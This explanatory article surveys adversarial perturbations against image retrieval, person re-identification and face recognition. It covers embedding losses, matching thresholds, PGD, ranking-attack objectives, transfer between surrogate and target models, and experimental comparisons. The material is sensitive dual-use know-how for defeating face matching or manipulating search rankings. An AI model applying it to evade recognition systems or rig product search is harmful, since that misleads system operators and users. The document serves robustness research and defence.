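# Transfer of adversarial perturbations to image retrieval, person re-identification and face recognition models

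## How similarity search and face matching work, and what transfer means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, computed to make a neural network process the image incorrectly. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes, so an attack clearly succeeds if it changes the label. Image search engines, face recognition systems and systems that follow a pedestrian from one camera to another have no such list. They convert each image into a vector of numbers and compare it with stored vectors, and most of the people, places or products they process in use were not in their training data.

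To disturb such a system, an attacker therefore has to change the vector the network produces, usually without access to the network itself. Attackers commonly compute the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate model, and then try it on the target model. If it works there too, the perturbation has transferred. Researchers use the word "transfer" for several situations that differ in what information or access the attacker lacks, and this affects the success rate a good deal.

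### Training an embedding model

An embedding model is a network that maps an image to a vector, called an embedding or descriptor. A good model places photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. Two embeddings are close if their Euclidean distance is small or their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is high. For vectors of length one, each measure determines the other, since the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

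One way to train such a model starts from ordinary classification. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, treat each person in the training set as a class. Their network turns a face into 512 numbers, and a last layer holds another 512-number vector for every training identity, which acts as a centre for that person's photos. Write θ_y for the angle between a photo's embedding and the right person's centre, and θ_j for the angles to everyone else's. The loss for one photo, which training tries to make small, is

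$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where s is a fixed scale (64) and m is a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The margin works as a handicap. A photo 30 degrees from its own centre incurs the loss of one at 59 degrees, so training keeps pulling it inwards even when the plain classification would already be right. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, had already put an angular margin into the loss, and they stated the aim behind it: the largest distance between two photos of one person should be smaller than the smallest distance between photos of two different people. Plain classification doesn't require that. It only requires that the classes be separable.

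The other way skips classes and trains on comparisons. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, use triplets: an anchor photo a, a positive p of the same person, and a negative n of someone else. With f for the network, the triplet loss is

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

and they set the margin α to 0.2. Suppose the squared distance to the positive is 0.5 and to the negative 0.6. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training pulls the positive in and pushes the negative out. Once the negative lies at 0.7 or beyond, the triplet contributes nothing, which is why the choice of triplets matters so much. Too many easy ones teach the network little. But Schroff and colleagues found that picking the hardest negatives early on could produce embedding collapse, a failure in which every image gets nearly the same embedding. They settled on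 "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther away than the positive but still inside the margin.

Pair losses are simpler still. The contrastive loss penalises two images of the same person by their squared distance, and two images of different people only when they are closer than a set margin. Person re-identification matches pedestrians across cameras, and Ye, Shen and colleagues (2020) list a combination of the classification and triplet losses among its most popular training methods in *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification*.

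Whichever loss the developer picks, the training classes are not used after training. Deng and colleagues drop the last layer (which would hold about 43 million weights for their set of 85,000 people), keep the 512 numbers, and make sure that nobody appears in both the training and test data. The re-identification method in *Deep Cosine Metric Learning for Person Re-Identification* (2018) also removes the classifier, then finds unseen people by nearest-neighbour search. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) write that face recognition algorithms "have no built-in notion of a particular person". The network is a generic feature extractor, and the operator decides whom it will recognise by storing photos of those people.

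In an open label set, the people, places or products that appear in use were not classes in training. "Open set" has a second meaning in face recognition. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and Rudd, 2017) uses the term for searches in which the person photographed may not be among the stored people, so the system must be able to reject the search. Both conditions usually hold in a deployed system.

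### Three systems that compare embeddings

Ranked image retrieval is the simplest case. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, describe it as an embedding model plus a gallery of stored images. The model embeds a user's query image, and the system returns the gallery images in order of distance from the query. No threshold applies, so there is always a top result, even if it is a poor match.

Person re-identification is a retrieval task in which the query shows a pedestrian from one surveillance camera and the gallery holds crops of pedestrians from others. Ye and colleagues describe the process as collecting video, cropping out the people with a detector, labeling them across cameras, training the model, and ranking the gallery images. Much of the published work uses Market-1501, a set of 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras. Its scoring rule, as described in *Triplet Online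 Instance Matching Loss for Person Re-identification* (2020), ignores gallery images of the query person taken by the same camera as the query, because they would be too easy to match. In most re-identification benchmarks, the query person is also always in the gallery, which isn't guaranteed in a real search.

Face matching comes in two forms. One-to-one verification compares two photos and treats them as the same person if their similarity reaches a threshold, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many identification compares one photo, the probe, with every stored face. Liu and colleagues point out that identification amounts to repeated verification. Grother and colleagues describe two ways of running it: the system may return only the candidates above a threshold, or it may always return a fixed number, say fifty, for a human to look through. A perturbation that slightly lowers the right person's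 score can drop it below the threshold in the first kind of search, yet leave that person at the top of the list in the second.

### Measuring a match, and measuring the damage

Recall at 1 (R@1) is the share of queries whose top result is correct. If 940 of 1,000 queries return a correct image in first place, R@1 is 0.94. Re-identification researchers call this rank-1 accuracy. Rank-k is the share of queries with a correct image anywhere in the first k results, as in *Deep learning-based person re-identification methods* (2021).

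R@1 checks only the top result, while mean average precision (mAP) takes into account where every correct result ranks. For example, if the gallery holds three images of the query person and they rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, the shares of results that are correct down to each of those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. Their average, 0.72, is the average precision for that query, and mAP is the mean over all queries. If the three images ranked 1st, 50th and 100th instead, R@1 would be unchanged but the average precision would fall to 0.36. The gap between the two scores can be wide in practice. On MSMT17, a harder re-identification set, the best figures that Ye and colleagues gave in 2020 were 82.3% for R@1 and 60.8% for mAP. An attack can also hurt the two scores unequally, for instance by pushing a person's harder images down the ranking while the easiest one stays first.

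Drop rate is the share of the clean score that a model loses under attack. If R@1 goes from 0.80 to 0.20, the drop rate is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. A weaker model that goes from 0.40 to 0.10 has the same drop rate, so the figure means little without the clean score.

The central number in face verification is the threshold. Schroff and colleagues illustrate theirs with pairs of faces that a squared distance of 1.1 separates correctly, on a scale from 0 to 4. For unit-length vectors, that equals a cosine similarity of 0.45. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. In *Annex 12* (2019), NIST set its threshold to give a false match rate of 0.00003, or 30 in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026) reported a stricter default of one in a million for NIST's one-to-one test.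 At that rate, one vendor's algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs in its best category, and searching a gallery of a million people with a photo of someone not in the gallery would produce about one false match on average.

A stricter match threshold makes impersonation (being matched to a chosen other person) harder and dodging (no longer matching oneself) easier, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the threshold. Even a stated false match rate holds only for the photos used to measure it. Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million images through 189 algorithms and found that, at a fixed threshold, false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

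### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, write it out for embedding models. The attacker first picks a number to push up or down, such as the distance between the perturbed image's embedding and the original's. A network is a long chain of differentiable operations, so the attacker can compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a tiny change would raise that number. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and moves every pixel value by the same small step in that direction. Any value that has strayed too far from the original goes back to the allowed limit. Then the whole procedure repeats. In symbols, when the aim is to raise the number L,

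$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\right)$$

with α here the step size. (When L is the distance from the original embedding, its gradient gives no direction at the starting point, where the distance is zero, so an attacker who uses it begins from a slightly randomised copy.)

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far each colour value of a pixel may change. Ordinary digital images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Networks commonly take them rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows a change of at most 8 on the original scale. With a step size of 2, a value that starts at 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, then stays there because clipping undoes every further step. A change of 8 is small for one pixel, but a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, the size Deng and colleagues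 use, has 37,632 colour values, and the attack shifts nearly all of them in directions whose effects add up.

All of this requires the network's parameters, so it is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the parameters has to make a black-box attack, and the two main options are to transfer a perturbation from a surrogate or to send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs to work out a useful direction for the perturbation. Li and colleagues call the second option a query-based attack, whether the perturbed image is the query or is in the gallery. Their own method combines the two. They submit about 1,100 images to the search engine, train a surrogate on the returned rankings, and then refine the perturbation with further submissions. Their attack succeeded against Bing Visual Search, but this kind of success is weak evidence about transfer in the strict sense,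 because the perturbation is made using the target's outputs.

### Four things that may be unseen

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, define transferability as the ability of a perturbed example to affect models other than those used to create it. This core definition concerns only the model. They add that a black-box attacker may still have partial knowledge of the target, such as the kind of images it handles or its type of architecture. For a system that compares images, it helps to consider the model, its training data, the gallery and the queries separately.

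An unseen model may be very similar to the surrogate or very different from it. The term covers both a second copy of the same architecture, trained from a different random start, and a commercial system of unknown design. A high success rate on similar models may reflect a shared architecture, loss or image preprocessing, so it is only weak evidence that the attack will succeed as often on very different ones.

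Training data is the condition that experiments most easily leave unchanged. An experimenter with one public dataset will naturally train both surrogate and target on it, so both learn from the same photos of the same people. Li and colleagues object that a real attacker usually cannot get the target's training data. But changing the dataset complicates the results, because, as Ye and colleagues note, re-identification models lose a great deal of accuracy on a dataset other than their own even without an attack. If the target has a low clean score, a large drop rate may amount to only a few points.

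A ranking depends on every image in the gallery. If a perturbation moves a query's embedding by a fixed distance, the right image may still be nearest in a sparse gallery, but dozens of wrong images may now be closer in a crowded one. An attack that moves the embedding away from one stored photo may also fail because the gallery holds another photo of the same person, taken from a different angle.

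Whether the attacker has seen the queries depends on the attack. Someone who perturbs a photo before submitting it as a query has seen that query. A seller who alters a product picture so that it ranks higher in other people's searches has not seen their queries, and neither has the maker of a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern added unchanged to many images.

Papers may use "transfer" for any of these. In *FIDA* (2026), an attack on face encoders, the effect "transfers" to retrieval on VGGFace2, a set of celebrity photos. *FIDA* froze the encoder it had altered and ran it on these new photos, with separate query and gallery images. The share of searches whose top result belonged to a demographic group chosen by the attacker was 44 percentage points higher than with a clean encoder. Because the altered encoder itself was tested, the figure is not evidence that an image perturbed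 on one model works on another.

"Unseen" can have a fifth meaning, that the people in the test images are new to the model. This meaning is misleading because, with an open label set, those people are new to the model even without an attack. "Tested on unseen identities" therefore describes normal operation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal analysis can prove that a perturbation must transfer between two models that meet certain conditions, but it leaves open whether real networks meet them. Controlled experiments let researchers vary one factor hidden from the attacker at a time. Careful experiments also test random noise under the same size limit, to check that the computed pattern matters and that the target isn't simply fragile. The weakness of these experiments is that they usually use academic models, often trained on the same few public datasets.

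Tests on commercial services are closer to the attacks people worry about. The perturbation has to survive face detection, alignment and any resizing before it reaches a network whose identity and matching threshold are unknown. A success is hard to dismiss, but a failure has many possible causes, and the vendor may replace the model a week later.

Re-testing altered photos against later models is a good check on claims that the alterations will protect people for years. No information about the target model can have influenced a perturbation made before that model existed.

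Experiments with hardened models, which developers have trained on perturbed images, test whether a defence holds, but their transfer results are easy to over-interpret. A perturbation computed on a surrogate model is only one of many within the perturbation budget, and rarely the most damaging one for the target. A hardened model that withstands it may still fail against an attacker who has the hardened model's parameters.

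## What an attack on a ranking has to change

Projected gradient descent needs a number to maximise or minimise. For a classifier, the score of the correct class works. A retrieval system returns a ranking instead, and researchers have proposed half a dozen numbers to optimise in its place. These differ in what the attacker must know about the gallery and in how the ranking changes if the optimisation succeeds. Most have a counterpart for an attacker who perturbs a gallery image rather than the query.

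### How far a query has to move

Suppose a network maps every image to a unit vector in a plane, so a single angle describes each embedding. The query lies at 0 degrees, its true match at 20 degrees, and a distractor (a picture of something else) at 60 degrees. The match has a cosine similarity of 0.940 to the query and the distractor has 0.500, so the match ranks first.

Suppose a query embedding lies at 0 degrees, its match at 20 and a distractor at 60, with images ranked by cosine similarity. If an attacker turns the query to 45 degrees, its cosine similarity is 0.906 with the match and 0.966 with the distractor, so the distractor ranks first. If the attacker turns it to −45 degrees instead, the similarities are 0.423 and −0.259. The match still ranks first, and its lead has grown from 0.44 to 0.68. Both perturbations move the embedding the same distance, so a large embedding shift does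 not guarantee a ranking failure.

Verification with a threshold of 0.5 gives the opposite results. At −45 degrees the system rejects the match because it falls below the threshold. At 45 degrees the system still accepts the match, although a search would rank the distractor above it.

The rule behind the example holds in any number of dimensions. Write q′ for the perturbed query's embedding, p for the match and n for the distractor, all of length one. The distractor ranks above the match exactly when

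$$q'\cdot(n-p) > 0$$

so the only part of the move that counts is the part along the line from the match to the distractor. In the plane, the sign changes at 40 degrees, halfway between the two images, or at −140 degrees if the query turns the other way. With a third dimension, the query can also turn at right angles to both images, and then the order changes only past 90 degrees.

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, approach the same problem through the triangle inequality. They call a reference embedding a guide. The attacker moves away from a pushing guide, which shows the same person as the attacked image, or towards a pulling guide, which shows someone else. If g is a pushing guide and x is another photo of that person, then

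$$d(q',g) \le d(q',x) + d(x,g)$$

Photos of one person should lie close together, so d(x,g) is small, and by the triangle inequality a query that ends up far from g must also end up far from x. In the plane, a 45-degree turn moves the query a straight-line distance of 0.765. The match started 0.347 away, so it must finish at least 0.418 away whichever direction the query took. But the inequality doesn't constrain the query's distance to the distractor. Bouniot and colleagues note that a push can send the embedding into a region with no other person's images, and it then has to travel farther before the ranking changes.

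Pulling a query toward a distractor also has a weakness, because the match can stay near the top of the ranking. In this tiny gallery, a query that lands exactly on the distractor at 60 degrees is still only 40 degrees from its match, which would rank second. Zhou and colleagues state that all ranking attacks need a notable shift distance and a correct direction.

### Objectives that need only the query

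The simplest approach is to use an attack designed for classifiers. An attacker with the surrogate's parameters can put back the classification layer that developers remove after training. In *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) write the class scores as z = Wf + b, where f is the embedding and each row of W is the weight vector for one training class. The attacker can lower the score of the most likely class or raise the score of the least likely one. In their analysis, the first choice pushes the embedding along −W_max, where W_max is the weight vector of the most likely class, and the second pushes it along W_min, the weight vector of the least likely class.

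These are directions between training classes, and the query usually belongs to none of them. For a pedestrian the network never saw in training, the "most likely class" is the training person who looks most similar. Moving away from that person's weight vector may not move the query away from its own matches. Zheng and colleagues add that the attack changes the embedding only as a by-product of changing the scores. The embedding does change, because W and b are fixed and the scores can't change unless f does.

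Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, use a version of this objective as a baseline. Retrieval datasets often lack class labels, so they group the embeddings into clusters, use the cluster numbers as labels and train a classifier on them. With t the label of the clean image and [·]₊ meaning "this value, or zero if it is negative", the attacker minimises

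$$L = \left[z_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} z_i(x')\right]_+$$

This loss reaches zero, and no longer moves the query, as soon as any other class overtakes t. Suppose that in the plane a boundary between two training classes runs at −10 degrees. Turning the query to −15 degrees changes its label and brings the loss to zero, but the match is then 35 degrees away and the distractor 75, so the search result is unchanged. *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019), whose own attack perturbs gallery images, raises the same objection and illustrates it with two images that cross a class boundary while the distance between them changes little.

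Zheng and colleagues therefore drop the classes and work on the embedding directly. Their opposite-direction attack minimises

$$L = \left\|\frac{f(x')}{\|f(x')\|}+\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}\right\|^2$$

which is zero when the perturbed query points exactly opposite to the clean one. Pushing the embedding away from its clean position sounds like a different idea, but for vectors of length one it is the same objective. The loss above equals 2 plus twice the cosine between the two embeddings, so lowering it raises their squared distance by the same amount. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, write the non-targeted attack as minimising the cosine itself, plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

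The distance and the cosine both have a zero gradient at the clean embedding, so the attacker needs a slightly randomised start. Bouniot and colleagues call their distance-based version the Self Metric Attack because it pushes the image's embedding away from its own clean embedding. Zheng and colleagues derive a non-zero starting gradient, −4 times the clean unit vector, but only because they leave the normalisation out of the derivative.

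If the optimisation reached the exact opposite direction, every similarity in the gallery would change sign and the ranking would reverse. In the plane, the match would score −0.940 and the distractor −0.500. The main attraction is that the attacker needs no knowledge of the gallery. Short of the exact opposite, this reversal is not guaranteed. The opposite-direction loss is 3.41 at both 45 and −45 degrees, but only one of these angles ranks the distractor above the match.

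### Why rank needs a substitute

An attacker who knows some of the gallery would like to optimise the rank itself. The rank of the match is 1 plus the number of gallery images closer to the query:

$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,p) = 1+\sum_{x\neq p} H\big(d(q,p)-d(q,x)\big)$$

where H, the step function, is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. As the query in the plane turns from 0 towards 40 degrees, the match stays at rank 1 the whole way, then jumps to rank 2. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so gradient descent gets no indication of which way to turn. Developers who want to train a model directly on average precision face the same obstacle, and *Smooth-AP* (2020) and *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* (2021) both replace the step with a smooth curve.

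The commonest replacement in attacks is the hinge from the triplet loss, with its margin α. An attacker can use it in two ways that look equivalent and aren't. One is to maximise the training loss:

$$\max_{x'}\ \left[\alpha+d(q',p)-d(q',n)\right]_+$$

The other is to swap the roles of match and distractor and minimise the result:

$$\min_{x'}\ \left[\alpha+d(q',n)-d(q',p)\right]_+$$

In the plane, the clean query is 0.347 from the match and 1.000 from the distractor. With a margin of 0.1, the bracket in the first version is 0.1 + 0.347 − 1.000 = −0.553, so the hinge and its gradient are both zero. They stay at zero until the query has turned about 37 of the 40 degrees it needs. The second version starts at 0.753, has a useful gradient from the beginning, and reaches zero only once the distractor is closer than the match by the margin.

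Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, deal with this problem in attacks on systems that work out where a camera is by retrieving geo-tagged pictures. They raise the score

$$s(x') = \alpha+\min_{p\in P} d(q',p)-\min_{n\in N} d(q',n)$$

where P holds the query's correct images, N the five nearest wrong ones under the clean query, and α is 0.1. They use the raw score without the hinge, because the hinge has zero gradient on a confidently correct query, and those are exactly the queries an attack has to change. A robustness test with the hinge could leave them untouched and credit the model with resisting an attack that never started. Kira and colleagues also count a success only when the true ranking against the full database has no correct image in first place, whatever the score says. (They developed the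 attack to train and test a defence.)

Another option is to replace the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Kira and colleagues use one in their defence, where the soft rank of a match is

$$\tilde r = 1+\sum_{n\in N}\sigma\!\left(\frac{d(q,p)-d(q,n)}{\tau}\right)$$

and the temperature τ sets how abruptly the curve rises. At their value of 0.05, the match in the plane has a soft rank of 1.000002, which is almost exactly right, but the slope of the curve there is only about 0.00004. Raising τ to 0.5 gives a slope of about 0.34, at the price of a soft rank of 1.21 for an image that is plainly first. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny slope is not fatal when there is a single term. In a sum over many gallery images, though, the terms for distant distractors practically vanish. *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* extends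 its sigmoid with a straight line where the slope would otherwise fade, but on the side where a wrong image is far ahead. That helps a developer correct a bad model. An attacker starts from the other side, with the match far ahead.

### Which images to compare

Swapping the roles in a triplet leaves open which two images to put in it. Li and colleagues take an image k from the query's own cluster and an image j from the farthest cluster, and minimise

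$$L=\sum\left[\alpha+d(f_j,f'_i)-d(f_k,f'_i)\right]_+$$

where f′ᵢ is the embedding of image i with the perturbation added. The sum runs over many images because their perturbation is universal.

The loss in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the farthest stranger with the nearest photo of the same person in a batch of training images. It reaches zero only when every stranger in the batch is closer than every photo of the right person by a set margin. This condition is much stricter than that of Kira and colleagues, which requires only one wrong image to rank above all the correct ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues train a second network to generate the perturbations. They argue that the mis-ranking loss may suit open-set problems in general, because it doesn't require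 the same class labels in training and use.

Bouniot and colleagues also aim for the farthest identity. Their Furthest-Negative Attack maximizes the summed distances to all available photos of the query person minus the summed distances to all photos in the farthest cluster, with no hinge. Using several photos gives a steadier estimate of the direction than using a single guide, whose position may be unusual. Targeting the farthest cluster is risky because the perturbation budget may be too small to move the query that far. A query that reaches the cluster ends up far from its own matches, but moving it towards a nearby distractor takes a smaller change and is enough to displace the correct top result.

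Zhou and colleagues (the 2021 paper on attack and defence in deep ranking) cover the attacker who cares about particular results. To lower a chosen set C of gallery images for one query, they minimise

$$L=\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{x\in X}\left[d(q',x)-d(q',c)\right]_+$$

with X the gallery. Each term is positive while a chosen image is still closer than some other image. To raise the chosen images, the attacker exchanges the two distances. Either attack can bring in absurd results, such as a shelf or a toaster for a picture of a lamp, and a user might notice. They therefore add a term that keeps some of the query's original top results near the top, with a weight that grows exponentially as those results slip.

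### Degrading the whole list

A triplet treats every wrongly ordered pair alike, whether it sits at the top of the list or on page forty. Li and colleagues wanted an objective that takes account of position, and they chose normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, a standard score in document search. If the image at position i has relevance grade yᵢ, the unnormalised score is

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i \frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

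and NDCG divides this by the DCG of the ideal order, so a perfect list scores 1. The logarithm discounts lower positions. With grades of 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, swapping a correct image in first place with a wrong one in second lowers DCG by 0.37. The same swap between tenth and eleventh place lowers it by 0.01.

NDCG depends on positions, so it has the same flat stretches and jumps as the rank. Li and colleagues get round this with a device from LambdaRank, a method for training document rankers. As *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) recounts, Burges and colleagues had noticed that training needs only the gradients, never the value of the loss. One can therefore write down a sensible gradient without knowing the function it came from, and make it bigger for pairs whose swap changes NDCG more. Write D_j for the distance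 from the query's embedding to that of gallery image j. For a perturbation δ, Li and colleagues use a gradient g that amounts to

$$g=\sum_{j\neq k}\lambda_{jk}\,\nabla_{\delta}\big(D_j-D_k\big),\qquad \lambda_{jk}=-\frac{|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{jk}|}{1+e^{D_j-D_k}}$$

where ΔNDCG is the change from swapping images j and k in the list. (Their printed formula has image j in both derivatives. The line before it shows that the second should be image k.) The weight is the LambdaRank weight, which *ScoreStop* (2026) writes out for documents, with distances in place of relevance scores. Because λ is negative, a step against this gradient lengthens the distance to j and shortens the distance to k.

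Li and colleagues turn a quality score into an attack by reversing the ideal order. They rank the cluster centres by distance from the query and treat the reversed list as perfect, so the farthest cluster gets the highest grade. The pairs with the most weight are then those whose swap would replace an image at the top with one from a very distant cluster. The full gallery is too long to process, so they sample a few images from every cluster.

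Unlike the swapped triplet, the list-wise objective uses the middle of the ranking as well as its two ends. It also has no hinge that sets a pair's weight to zero. With embeddings of length one, two distances can differ by at most 2, so the factor in the weight that depends on them stays between 0.12 and 0.88. A pair the attack has already reversed therefore keeps contributing, which may help widen the margin but also uses some of the perturbation budget on a pair that is already in the desired order.

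### Choosing what the search returns

Tolias and colleagues reverse the usual purpose. Their user wants to search for a private picture without showing it to the search engine. The user takes an unrelated carrier image, such as a flower, and alters it until its descriptor matches that of the hidden target image, say a tower. The loss is

$$L = 1-h(x)\cdot h(x_t)+\lambda\|x-x_c\|^2$$

with h the normalised descriptor, x_t the target, x_c the carrier and λ a weight on visible change. There is no fixed limit per pixel. The penalty keeps the image looking like the carrier, which is also how the method hides the target.

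If an attack makes an image's descriptor identical to the target's, the search returns the same list for both in any gallery, including one the attacker has never seen. Pushing the descriptor away from its original position gives no such guarantee. If the attacked and target descriptors differ by a distance η, then by the triangle inequality their distances to any gallery image differ by at most η. Two results can therefore change places only if their distances from the target are within 2η of each other.

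The guarantee requires the attacker to know how the system computes its descriptor. Tolias and colleagues assume access to the convolutional part of the network, which produces a grid of values for each of many channels, and they vary the rest. The attacker may not know the pooling method, which reduces each channel to one number. Matching the entire grid gives the same descriptor under any pooling, but traces of the target then tend to appear in the altered picture. Matching only the histogram of values in each channel is enough for any global pooling that ignores location, such as taking the maximum or the average.

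The attacker also doesn't know the image size. Perturbations tend to consist of fine detail, which different implementations of image resizing treat differently. Tolias and colleagues blur the image during the optimisation and average the loss over several sizes, so that the attack transfers across different settings of a known network. They call transfer to fully unseen networks "challenging".

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, leave the chosen products near the top and change only their order, since a product's position affects how many shoppers click on it. For k chosen images in a desired order c₁, c₂, …, c_k, they minimise

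$$L=\sum_{i<j}\left[d(q',c_i)-d(q',c_j)\right]_+$$

plus the term for raising ranks, which keeps the images visible. Five products give ten pairs. If the attacker wants the order 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, then four pairs are already right and six are wrong. Kendall's τ, the share of right pairs minus the share of wrong ones, starts at −0.2 and reaches 1 when the order is complete.

Some orders are impossible at any perturbation budget, which is why Zhou and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ to a plain success rate. Suppose three embeddings lie on a straight line in the order 1, 2, 3, and the attacker wants 1, 3, 2. To be nearer to 3 than to 2, the query must lie beyond the midpoint of 2 and 3, where it is also nearer to 3 than to 1. Embeddings of length one can't lie exactly on a line, but some orders are still hard to reach. With results at 0, 20 and 40 degrees in the plane, only a query between 200 and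 210 degrees produces the order 1, 3, 2, and it points almost directly away from all three.

### From the surrogate's space to the target's

The guarantees so far apply only to distances in the network that produced the gradient. The target model computes its own embeddings, possibly with a different number of dimensions, and the coordinates alone don't show which direction in one space corresponds to a direction in the other. Even applying the same rotation to all of a network's embeddings would change their coordinates without changing any distance or ranking. The two spaces can be compared only through images, by checking where the same perturbed image falls relative to the same gallery images in each.

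A mild difference between the two embedding spaces can undo an attack. Suppose the target's embeddings are the surrogate's with the vertical coordinate shrunk to a tenth and the vector then rescaled to unit length. The match moves from 20 degrees to 2.1, and the distractor from 60 to 9.8. The perturbed query, which broke the surrogate's ranking, moves from 45 degrees to 5.7. It is now 3.6 degrees from the match and 4.1 from the distractor, so the match ranks first again. The attack would have survived if the perturbed query's surrogate embedding had matched the distractor's exactly, because identical vectors remain identical after the same processing.

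Real networks differ in less orderly ways, so the nearest distractor in the surrogate may be a distant image in the target. An objective built on particular gallery images can then fail even if the perturbation moves the target's embedding a long way. An objective that only pushes away from the clean query avoids this problem, but it finds a direction that works in both models only by chance. Attackers may average their losses over several surrogates, hoping that a direction harmful in all of them will harm other models too. Bai and colleagues average distances rather than class scores, because the number of class scores can differ between networks.

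The formulas don't determine whether a direction that is harmful in one embedding space is harmful in another. That depends on what the two networks have learned to treat as similar, and only experiments on pairs of networks can measure it. These experiments have to record the target's ranking as well as how far its embedding moved, because the turn to −45 degrees would look like a success if they recorded only the movement.

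## Experiments comparing classifier-based and ranking-based perturbations

Whether perturbations made on a classifier disrupt image search or face matching depends on two separate choices by the attacker. One is the loss, which can target a change of class or a change in the distances between embeddings. The other is the surrogate's weights, which can be trained to classify images or to compare them. The attacker can combine these freely, for instance by using a triplet loss on a network trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photos.

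When the attacker has full access to the target model, embedding losses damage retrieval more than classification losses do, except at the smallest perturbation budgets. The most direct evidence on transfer comes from a face recognition experiment, where embedding losses also did more damage. A classifier can be a useful surrogate, but the best evidence for this comes from target models whose training started from that classifier's weights.

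### Changing the loss with full access to the model

In their 2018 work on universal perturbations, Li and colleagues compared a classification loss, a swapped triplet loss and the list-wise NDCG objective on landmark search. They attacked six models, made by pairing each of three networks with max pooling and generalised-mean pooling. For each model and loss, they computed one perturbation from 1,691 photos and added it to queries for buildings in Oxford and Paris. The table gives the mean drop rate over mAP and the share of correct images in the first ten results.

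| Target model | Classification loss | Triplet loss | List-wise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, maximum | 15.5% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| AlexNet, generalised mean | 43.5% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| VGG-16, maximum | 61.8% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16, generalised mean | 57.6% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-101, maximum | 31.3% | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-101, generalised mean | 23.8% | 66.7% | 68.5% |

On all six models, the list-wise loss gives the strongest attack, followed by the triplet loss and then the class-based loss. The triplet loss gains about 5 points over the class-based loss on the VGG-16 models and 43 on ResNet-101 with generalised-mean pooling, while the list-wise loss gains only 1 to 4 more. On the original Paris photos, however, the triplet loss did slightly better than the list-wise loss against VGG-16 with maximum pooling, reducing mAP to 23.8% compared with 25.4%. Most of the benefit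 therefore comes from attacking distances instead of classes, and optimising the full ranking adds little.

The classification baseline had an unusual advantage because its labels were clusters of the target model's own embeddings. Li and colleagues remark that such labels carry more information about the target than true labels and could help the attack. Labels from an unrelated dataset might have done worse. However, the loss they chose stops pushing an image once it has barely crossed a class boundary, which may explain part of the baseline's weakness. A classification loss without this stopping rule would have made a fairer comparison.

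Zheng and colleagues tested three classification attacks that have no such stopping point, and computed a separate perturbation for each query. Their target was a ResNet-50 re-identification model with an R@1 of 88.6% on clean Market-1501 queries. At a budget of 2/255, the three classification attacks and the opposite-direction attack all left R@1 between 81% and 84%, and one of the classification attacks was slightly stronger than the rest. At 8/255, the best classification attack reduced R@1 to 28.1%, and the opposite-direction attack reduced it to 11.0%. At 16/255, the figures were 4.9% and 0.7%.

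The difference was larger further down the list. At 16/255, the best classification attack left a correct image among the first ten results for 14.3% of queries, compared with 2.9% for the opposite-direction attack. A classification loss can remove the correct person from the top result without moving that person's other photos far from the query.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, on a ten-class image classifier. At a budget of 2/255, an iterative classification attack cut its accuracy from 93.1% to 15.5%, while the opposite-direction attack cut it only to 57.0%. Even at 16/255, the opposite-direction attack did not beat the best classification attack at reducing top-1 accuracy. Each attack did best on the output its loss was designed for, which makes the retrieval result more convincing because it rules out the opposite-direction attack simply being a better optimiser.

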